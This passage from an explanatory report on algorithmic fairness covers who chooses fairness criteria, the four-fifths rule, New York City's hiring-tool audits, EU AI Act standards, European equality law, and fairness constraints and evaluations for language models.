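Ten participants said they involved stakeholders or experts when collecting requirements, but the people they consulted included supervisors, colleagues and clients. Ten participants, including some of the same people, said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, so an outsider could not find out which criterion a team had used or why. Some participants were also unsure what a criterion was. One researcher said a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Another participant considered a chatbot fair if it gave equal results when the same query came from Christians and from Muslims, which is a sensible test close to counterfactual fairness.

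The sample is small, and several participants worked on subjects such as remote sensing or wireless networks, where there may be no obvious decision subject to consult. But the invitations did not mention fairness, so the participants were probably more typical than volunteers for a fairness study. The interviews can't show how often banks or welfare agencies consult the people they assess, but they do suggest that the people preparing the data choose the criterion when nobody assigns that choice.

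### The four-fifths rule

One might expect discrimination law, rather than engineers, to decide which criterion applies. The best-known numerical threshold in American discrimination law is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, an agency divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. It generally treats a result below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts the group at a disadvantage.

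Suppose an employer's model picks 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women for interview. The ratio is

$$\frac{38/100}{50/100}=76\%$$

so the employer falls short, and would reach 80% by interviewing two more women. Because the rule uses a ratio, the gap it allows depends on how selective the employer is:

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Gap in percentage points | Below four fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
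| 50% | 38% | 76% | 12 | Yes |
| 10% | 7% | 70% | 3 | Yes |
| 90% | 72% | 80% | 18 | No |

The employer in the last row rejects 28% of women and 10% of men, yet only the other two fall below the line.

Developers often treat the four-fifths rule as demographic parity with a tolerance, which it resembles, but in law it only helps decide whether an employer must justify its selection procedure. Agencies may act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger one based on very few people. An employer whose procedure has a disparate impact can defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity. An employer may therefore be acting lawfully with a ratio of 70% or unlawfully with a ratio of 85%.

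American law also restricts how an employer may close the gap. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Setting a separate threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues propose, is therefore a risky way for an employer to meet the American agencies' ratio.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability, the idea behind the rule, as far as possible. It also told agencies to give enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, then began closing complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The order could not repeal the law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into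 the employment statute in 1991. Workers can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and the money themselves, which is hard when only the employer knows the selection rate.

### New York City's audits

New York City tried to make such rates public. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so the audit should detect a tool that disadvantages only women of one ethnicity.

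The city did not set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 40% and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue. The law therefore specifies a measure but leaves readers of the audit to decide what ratio is acceptable. It also does not cover age or disability. Selection rates do not show whether the tool rejects qualified people more often in one group than in another.

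For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may therefore be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its managers have enough discretion for the law not to apply.

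The city did little to find out which. An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. This is poor evidence that employers comply, because candidates can hardly complain about a tool they have not heard of. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

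### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act focuses more on how developers work. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, lists software that sorts job applications and software that scores people's credit among them. Under Article 10, developers of these systems ("providers" in the Act) must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article doesn't specify a fairness criterion or how far a system may depart from one.

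The legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer conclude that the EU AI Act imposes no fairness requirement on AI systems or their operators. The European Parliament proposed a principle of fairness, but the final text left it out, according to the abstract of their paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026). Davis and Schwemer expect any practical content for fairness to come from related duties, such as non-discrimination, or from harmonised standards.

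Harmonised standards are technical documents that two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but the law presumes that a system that conforms to one meets the corresponding requirements. This gives companies a strong reason to adopt whatever the standard contains. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management was ready. Partly because of this delay, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

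The most important standard for fairness constraints is the draft prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026. As described in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the draft requires providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list of protected traits in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, they must choose and justify a metric, and they must set their tolerances before testing. They record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The draft states that a system cannot do best on every metric at once.

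Under such a standard, the lender from the earlier sections could name equal opportunity as its metric and pass with a gap of zero. If it named predictive parity with a tolerance of ten points, the same model would fail, because the share of approved applicants who repay differs by 17 points between groups. Fixing the tolerance in advance stops the lender from loosening it after a bad result. This is less effective against a lender that has run a similar model for years and already knows roughly which metrics it would pass. Requiring the lender to justify its choice could help, but only if someone with the power to reject a poor justification reads it.

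Napolitano objects that most high-risk systems do not need an external audit before use, and that providers share the bias profile only with the authorities. The people affected therefore have no right to know which objective the provider chose or what gap it considers acceptable. She also notes that the draft requires tests of the data and the system's outputs but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. A lender could therefore comply without checking whether its additional loans left borrowers worse off, as they did in the model of delayed impact by Liu, Dean and their co-authors.

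### Who writes the standard, and who fills in the form

If a standard settles what counts as acceptable bias, it matters who sits on the committee that writes it. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into this after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the complaint pointed out that CEN and CENELEC need not publish participants' names or the minutes of their meetings. It also alleged that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests among the participants.

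On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these organisations develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her office can investigate EU institutions and make recommendations, but it cannot force the Commission to follow them. More transparency would let outsiders see who argued for a given rule, but it would not give welfare recipients or rejected job applicants the time and expertise to argue for a different one.

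The Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies and lenders that score people's credit, to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which is open for comments until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27, which covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they may suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and how people can complain. Organisations will have to send the results to a supervisory authority once the duty takes effect on 2 December 2027.

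These questions cover several concerns that no constraint on a model can express, such as whether an applicant can find somebody to correct a mistake. But Article 27 does not require an organisation to ask the people affected, so a bank could complete the assessment without speaking to an applicant. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims without creating duties, suggests that organisations could involve representatives of the people affected where appropriate.

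### Equality case by case

European equality law applies to these systems whatever the standards contain, and it has no four-fifths rule. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examine how courts decide whether a neutral-looking rule indirectly discriminates. A claimant must show that the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others in a similar situation. Judges decide in each case which people to compare, what counts as a disadvantage, how large it must be and what evidence can prove it. Wachter and her co-authors call this "contextual equality" and argue that a system that applies one fixed metric everywhere cannot reproduce it.

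A British case shows how much room judges have to reach decisions that nobody could fully predict from a tolerance chosen in advance. Until the late 1990s, only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, well above four fifths. In 1999 the European Court of Justice thought these figures did not, on the face of it, show a considerable difference, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, most of the judges in the House of Lords found the gap had persisted long enough to count. The claimants still lost because the government had an adequate justification for the rule.

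Sometimes the gap is so large that the choice of threshold hardly matters. Napolitano describes how the campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook in France without targeting either sex. Women made up 93% of those who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France both found the delivery discriminatory in 2025. Meta rejected the French ruling. It had argued that it was only finding the people most likely to be interested, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine.

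Wachter and her co-authors want judges to have statistics. People often notice when a manager treats them worse than a colleague, but they cannot see how an algorithm treated thousands of others, so claimants need figures they can bring to court. The proposed measure starts from demographic disparity, which exists when a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people approved. At the original lender, group B has 62 of the 112 refusals (55%) and 38 of the 88 approvals (43%), a disparity of 12 percentage points.

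Conditional demographic disparity repeats this comparison among people who share some characteristic $R$ that might explain the difference:

$$P(G=B\mid \hat Y=0,R=r)-P(G=B\mid \hat Y=1,R=r)$$

Suppose 50 people in A and 30 in B have a permanent job, and the lender approves 80% of applicants with one and 20% of those without.

| | B's share of refusals | B's share of approvals | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
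| Everyone | 62 of 112 (55%) | 38 of 88 (43%) | 12 points |
| Permanent job | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 0 |
| No permanent job | 56 of 96 (58%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 0 |

The disparity disappears when we compare people with the same kind of job. The lender would argue that job security is a legitimate reason to approve someone. A claimant could answer that local employers keep people from B on temporary contracts, so comparing only people with similar jobs hides the disadvantage. The measure gives the court both sets of figures, and the judge decides which comparison is right. Amazon later added the measure to its software for detecting bias in models.

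When the conditional disparity is zero in every row, the lender satisfies conditional statistical parity, the measure that participants in EARN Fairness most often ranked first. Those participants would also have had to agree on the condition. The measure's flexibility helps in court, where a judge can hear both sides about a system already in use. It helps a developer much less, because the developer has to choose a condition and a tolerance before training and may wait years for a judge to decide whether they were acceptable.

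### Whose choice would be legitimate?

Courts, committees and engineers all choose fairness criteria, so we can ask which of them has the right to. One answer is that experts should choose, because the subject is difficult. Many of the people whom Saha and colleagues tested misunderstood even a single criterion, and a badly chosen one can hurt those it is meant to protect. Experts can work out these consequences better than anyone else, but that doesn't qualify them to decide who should bear them. In the earlier hospital example, a statistician can calculate how many false alarms the hospital would cause by finding more cancers in group B, but she has no special authority to decide whether the extra detections are worth the false alarms. The experts available to write standards may also work for the companies that will have to follow them.

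If the question is about values, an elected legislature seems the natural body to settle it. Its members answer to the public, and its rules bind companies that would otherwise choose whatever suits them. As with surveys, the danger is that a majority will choose a criterion that favors itself. Constitutional rights and equality law can limit this danger, but judges then make part of the choice. Elected governments also change their policies. American agencies treated unequal selection rates as evidence of discrimination for decades, until a new president reversed that policy with one order. Legislators also often avoid the details, as they did in the AI Act, and so pass the choice back to experts.

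A third view is that people should seek agreement on how to choose the criterion instead of on the criterion itself. Gabriel's proposal for aligning AI with human values, described at the start, is one example. A more specific version comes from health care, where the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how an insurer could legitimately refuse to pay for a treatment when people disagree about priorities. They required the insurer to publish its reasons, to rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, to let people appeal, to revise its decisions in response to new arguments, and to accept oversight that enforces these conditions. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong applies the same conditions to the choice between fairness criteria. An applicant who preferred another criterion could then at least see why the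 bank rejected that criterion.

But people who disagree about fairness may disagree about the procedure too. Somebody has to decide who takes part, which options are open and when the discussion ends, and that person can influence the result as much as any expert. Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted to discuss whether the model should exist, but the city's procedure did not include that question. Negotiation methods such as EARN Fairness have the same difficulty, because the researchers chose the participants and the list of measures.

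The last position puts less weight on the initial choice of criterion and more on people's power to challenge the decisions that result. LaCroix argues that institutions have to keep managing misalignment, which includes letting affected communities contest and reshape decisions. European data protection law already gives people some of this power. If a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, they can usually demand human review, give their own view and contest the result. In 2023, in a case that began when a woman was refused a loan, the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to credit scores from the German company SCHUFA when a lender relies heavily on them. Challenges like hers can expose problems that experts and legislators did not foresee.

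However, people can contest only what they know about. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights. Even an applicant who knows that a model refused her cannot tell from that one refusal whether the lender refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. If she appeals, the official who hears her case still needs some standard of fairness to judge it by, so a right to contest cannot replace the choice of a criterion. Such a right also leaves the work of finding discrimination to the people with the least time and information. The Facebook cases depended on a campaign group that could afford to buy advertisements and count who saw them.

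Of these objections, the lack of information is the easiest to address, because the draft European standard would already make companies write down much of what people need. If the law also made them publish the metric, the tolerance, the measured gaps and the reasons, a borrowers' association could challenge a lender's criterion before the lender had refused anyone. Companies may object that publication would reveal trade secrets or help applicants cheat, but a gap in approval rates reveals very little about how a model scores a particular file. New York's experience suggests that a duty to publish achieves little unless a regulator checks who has complied. The regulator would also need the power to reject a company's justification, because otherwise a lender could keep its criterion even after the association had refuted its reasons.

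## Do fairness constraints work for language models?

The lender in the earlier sections makes one kind of decision about one population, and it can later compare some of its decisions with what happened. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in response to a prompt, which is whatever the user types. The same model may draft a condolence letter, explain a tax form and rank job applicants. It has no single positive decision whose rate we could compare between groups, and nobody can list the population it serves. Often there is also no true label. For example, no later event shows whether a condolence letter was correct.

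To apply a group criterion anyway, researchers replace the decision with a score. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) adapts demographic parity in this way, using a reward model, which is a second model that rates the quality of answers. If $X_G$ is the mix of prompts associated with group $G$ and $R(x)$ is the rating of the answer to prompt $x$, the criterion requires

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X_A}[R(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X_B}[R(x)]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

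Suppose answers to easy questions score 0.9 and answers to hard ones 0.5, whoever asks. If 80% of group A's questions are easy but only half of group B's are, the averages are 0.82 and 0.70. The model fails a constraint that allows a gap of at most 0.1, even though it answers any given question equally well for both groups. Credit scoring has the same problem when risk is distributed differently within each group, but a lender can check its scores against repayments, while the score here is only another model's estimate of quality.

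### Is a fair language model impossible?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that no general-purpose language model can be fair by the standard technical definitions, and that better data and methods would not change this. Their claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems, which rule out certain combinations of criteria, because they think a model cannot satisfy even one nontrivial criterion. Their argument is not mathematical and depends on four informal points.

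First, a developer cannot keep information about sensitive traits from a language model. Ordinary text is full of these traits, and removing them damages the text. If a story says that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting where she grew up removes the reason the trip was easy. Models can also infer an author's age, location and gender from their online writing.

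Different uses also need different criteria. A bank may want its model to ignore gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing gender from the model would help with the first task but harm the second, and removing every trait that is sensitive in some context would leave little useful information. Individual fairness would need a measure of similarity that suits every task. Anthis and colleagues also cite a 2021 proof that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on.

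Third, some criteria protect the people who produce content, for instance by requiring a search engine to give websites a fair share of visitors. If a chatbot explains how to roast coffee without sending anyone to the websites it learned from, there are no visitors to share out. Finally, combining two fair models does not guarantee a fair system.

Much of this doesn't apply if an employer uses the model only to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject". The employer then has one decision and one population, and it can eventually see how the people it hires perform. It can compare interview rates between groups and set a tolerance, as with any other classifier. Anthis and colleagues accept that developers can use language models for conventional tasks like this and that evaluation in a specific context is tractable, but they respond that companies do not mainly sell or use the models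 this way. That is a good reason to distrust a vendor who calls a general-purpose model fair, but an employer should still test its own use of one.

The point about unawareness still applies, because the names, schools and hobbies on a CV reveal a lot about sex and ethnicity. But Kamiran and Calders found much the same with census tables, so this is a reason to test outcomes for any type of model. The point about combining models applies in full. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews only people whom two models both approve. Each model approves 50 men and 50 women, so each satisfies demographic parity. If the two models both approve 40 of the men but only 20 of the women, the employer interviews twice as many men as women. The employer would have to test the two models together to notice this.

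Language models also make screening harder to audit, because the vendor can update the model or the employer can reword its instructions. Either change may alter the gap, so a test result holds only for the model version and instructions tested. But they also make some tests easier, because an auditor can submit the same application thousands of times under different names, which would be impractical with a human recruiter. Anthis and colleagues warn that such tests change only what is visible in the text. Swapping the name doesn't capture how a woman's career might have differed from a man's.

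A developer whose model has thousands of uses can't run all these tests itself. LaCroix expects the problem to grow as models become more general and widely used, because more stakeholders with conflicting values will then depend on a system they know less about. He calls this the "scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI".

### Adding a limit to preference training

Developers can try to influence all these uses at once through training. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward. A constraint adds a second learned score, here called the cost, and limits its average:

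$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau$$

Here $y$ is model $\pi$'s answer to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost. The middle term penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version $\pi_0$. Developers can solve the problem with the Lagrangian method described earlier, by adding a weighted penalty on the cost.

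Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, used helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. They combined this with the Seldonian design described earlier, so their algorithm returns a model only if it passes a safety test on separate prompts. They compared it with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has the constraint but not the test. GPT-4 judged both methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's answers more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

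In a separate check, they allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model and ran the algorithm 30 times. It never returned one. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, so the result only just supports the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that users will send prompts like those in training, and it covers harm only as the cost model measures it.

A limit on average harm does not protect any particular group. Suppose each answer gets a harm score, where positive scores mean harm. Answers to a minority who send a tenth of the prompts average 5, and answers to everyone else average −1. The overall average is −0.4, so the model meets a limit of zero. For a fairness constraint, the developer would have to limit the gap between the groups' averages instead.

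Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, place such a limit on the reward model. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people actually preferred. Their version of demographic parity is

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[p\mid G=A]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid G=B]\,\bigr|\le\gamma$$

Despite its name, this criterion is closer to equal accuracy than to equal approval rates, because it requires the reward model to predict each group's recorded preferences about equally well. The paper also adapts equalized odds and counterfactual fairness.

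They tested the resulting models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to show whether a model relies on stereotypes. For some questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is that it can't be determined. On these questions, the bias score of Google's small Gemma 2 model fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with demographic parity, 10.6 with counterfactual fairness and 13.0 with equalized odds. Accuracy stayed at 63% to 64%. Equalized odds also reduced bias least in the other two models, but it produced the largest reduction for Gemma on a test of toxic language.

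These numbers are promising, but they don't isolate the effect of the constraint. Choi and colleagues compared their reward models with the original language models, and a reward model trained on the same data without a constraint might also have reduced bias. They also used the reward models to choose between answers rather than to retrain the language models, although they offer a proof that a fairer reward leads to a language model that is at least about as fair.

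### Serving the worst-off group

A developer can also do without a limit and maximise the reward of whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \Bigl\{\mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Bigr\}$$

Each group $u$ now has its own reward model $r_u$. Suppose a developer could choose between three language models, and 90% of users belong to the majority:

| | Reward for the majority | Reward for the minority | Average over all users |
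|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training selects Model 1. A constraint that allows no gap between the two groups selects Model 3, which is worse for both groups than Model 2. The worst-group objective selects Model 2, so it avoids this levelling down.

The minority benefits only if the developer knows what the minority wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, trained a small model to write film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted short, positive ones. With a separate reward model for each group, the minority's average score was 0.67 when it supplied 20% of the comparisons, but 0.59 when it supplied 1% and there were fewer to learn from. Training on the groups' true preferences gave a score of 0.81.

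Their remedy is to use everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how it differs. This raised the minority's score to 0.69 at a 1% share and 0.73 at 20%. In a second experiment, on math problems, this method helped minorities of up to 10% but did worse than separate reward models at 15% and 20%.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from separating groups' preferences. In a controlled setting, this raised overall accuracy in matching preferences from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Fairness need not reduce accuracy when the original problem was that a single reward model was used for people who wanted different things.

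The worst-group objective has a less obvious weakness. RLHF usually assumes that the chance of somebody preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y\text{ preferred to }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

People's comparisons do not settle how well one group is doing relative to another. Adding ten points to every reward in one group would leave all its predicted choices unchanged, but could change which group counts as worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale. Any such scale will give a lot of influence to the group that is hardest to please, even if it is hard to please because it wants the model to insult somebody else.

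### When equal treatment is the mistake

For some questions, the right answer depends on the group, but all these methods assume that a gap between groups is a fault. American law requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft, so a chatbot that gave both the same advice would mislead one of them. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a language model could pass 32 of 37 existing fairness tests by treating groups identically.

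In one set of 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half require the model to distinguish between groups and half require it not to. One question describes a shop that bans headwear and asks which item it may forbid a job applicant to wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The correct answer is the cap, because American employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

Wang and colleagues use two measures. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness falls when the model also distinguishes between groups in the second half. If a model correctly distinguishes in 600 of 1,000 cases where it should, and wrongly does so in 150 of 1,000 where it shouldn't, it scores

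$$\frac{600}{1000}=0.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{600}{600+150}=0.8$$

(For simplicity, this assumes the model never picks the wrong group in the first half.) A model that always treats groups alike scores zero for difference awareness.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on existing fairness tests scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on those tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers added instructions meant to remove bias, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences made models distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

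The researchers tested prompts and didn't retrain any models, but training with a constraint that rewards identical answers could well produce the same mistake. Some of the answers they count as correct are also disputable. One set of questions asks which groups deserve a greater effort to increase their representation in an occupation, and an opponent of affirmative action would reject the scoring. The researchers accept this and advise users to pick the question sets that match their own values. This objection doesn't apply to the questions about law or employment statistics.

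*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness* (2026) argues that models can recognise relevant differences but take a shortcut, treating a request to be fair as a request for equal treatment. Ten models did significantly better on four sets of questions when the researchers had them first identify the relevant difference and then decide what follows from it. If this explanation is right, developers could correct some of the failures without retraining the models.

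### Whose priorities does training instil?

Preference training also affects which stakeholders a model favours. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Each version ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability 50 times for each of eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs.

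| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked shareholders first | 69% | 28% |
| Ranked customers first | 8% | 42% |
| Distance from equal priority | 0.316 | 0.300 |

The value in the last row would be 0 if every stakeholder had the same average priority and 0.4 if the model gave the same ranking every time. Training therefore changed which stakeholders came first but hardly made the priorities more equal. The comparison covers one small model and can't separate the effect of training on values from the effect of training to follow instructions. Still, a company that adopted the second version would get a preference for customers without having chosen it.

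The company might also find such preferences hard to change. In another experiment, Park gave models a choice between a cautious option and a more profitable one, then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. Under this pressure, Llama reversed 67% of its initially cautious recommendations before training and 9% after. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reversed 25% and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 2%. In the fairness scenarios, pressure changed GPT's recommendation in four of nine cases and Claude's in none.

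Park sees a governance problem here, because the vendor decides which recommendations a company can obtain, but the companies' customers and job applicants may see an advantage. The experiment only applied pressure towards the less cautious option, and an applicant might prefer a screening tool that still treats people fairly when a manager in a hurry presses for a less cautious recommendation.

### Numbers or written principles

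Many expectations about a chatbot are easier to state in words than in a formula. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, developers write a list of principles. A model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers and to judge which of two answers is better. These judgements replace some of the human comparisons in RLHF.

Principles can also come from the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. One of the public's principles asked for answers that are accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. None of the fairness criteria in the earlier sections could express this. The model showed less bias on BBQ than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. But the models studied by Wang and colleagues did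 well on BBQ despite poor difference awareness, so this result doesn't show that the model treats people differently when it should.

People can read a written principle and decide whether they agree with its aim. A user can also point to a particular answer that violates it, which is not possible with a limit on a group average. However, people cannot tell from the wording how the model interprets the principle. One of the four instructions that made models ignore real differences came from the paper that introduced constitutional AI. Wang and colleagues observe that telling a model to be "unbiased" lets developers avoid deciding what an unbiased answer would be.

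A numerical constraint forces people to specify some of what they mean. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of a rule that the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%. Once somebody has defined harm and chosen the prompts, an auditor can test whether the model complies, which they couldn't do with an instruction to avoid harm where possible. But the auditor can't tell from the number whether the people affected would accept that definition of harm.

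Developers can combine a fairness constraint with a principle that stakeholders propose by counting how often a model violates the principle for each group. Suppose reviewers find that 30 of 1,000 answers about Muslims and 10 of 1,000 answers about Christians rely on a stereotype. The gap is two percentage points, so the model would fail if the constraint allowed a gap of only one point. The stakeholders could read the 40 answers and say whether the reviewers had understood the principle. But if reviewers often disagree about what counts as a stereotype, the gap may depend as much on who reviewed the answers as on how the model behaves.

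Most organisations buy access to a language model rather than train one. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained. An employer that screens applicants with a vendor's model therefore can't rely on such an algorithm, and a published list of principles doesn't prove that the model follows them. The employer has to measure its own interview rates, and if it has few applicants, the true gap between groups could be large even when the measured gap is zero.
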